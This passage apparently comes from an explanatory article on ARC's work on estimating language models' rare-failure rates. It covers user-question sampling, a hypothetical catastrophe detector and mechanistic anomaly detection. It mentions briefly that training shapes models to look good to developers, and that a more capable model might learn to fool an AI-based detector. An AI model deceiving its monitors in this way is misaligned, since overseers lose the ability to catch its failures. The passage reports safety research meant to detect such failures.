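Wu and colleagues call the general conjecture bold. It would imply, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

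### What the weights leave out

Even a perfect calculation of the failure rate from a language model's weights would need the operational profile, because the weights don't show how often users will ask for help with homework or with a relationship. ARC's researcher accepts that people have to measure this by sampling, and considers that safe because nothing has trained the users' questions to look harmless, whereas training has shaped the model to look good to its developers. If the mix of questions changes, people have to sample it again, but the calculation could then give a new failure rate without new tests of the model.

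The calculation also needs a definition of failure, such as ARC's hypothetical catastrophe detector. A detector made from other AI models could cover far more than a verifier's formula, but a model more capable than the detector might learn to fool it. The detector could also miss a kind of failure its designers hadn't considered.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's idea for catching failures that nobody has listed in advance. If researchers could explain why a model normally gives good answers, they could flag an answer that looks equally good but arises in a different way. Nobody has yet turned this into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.
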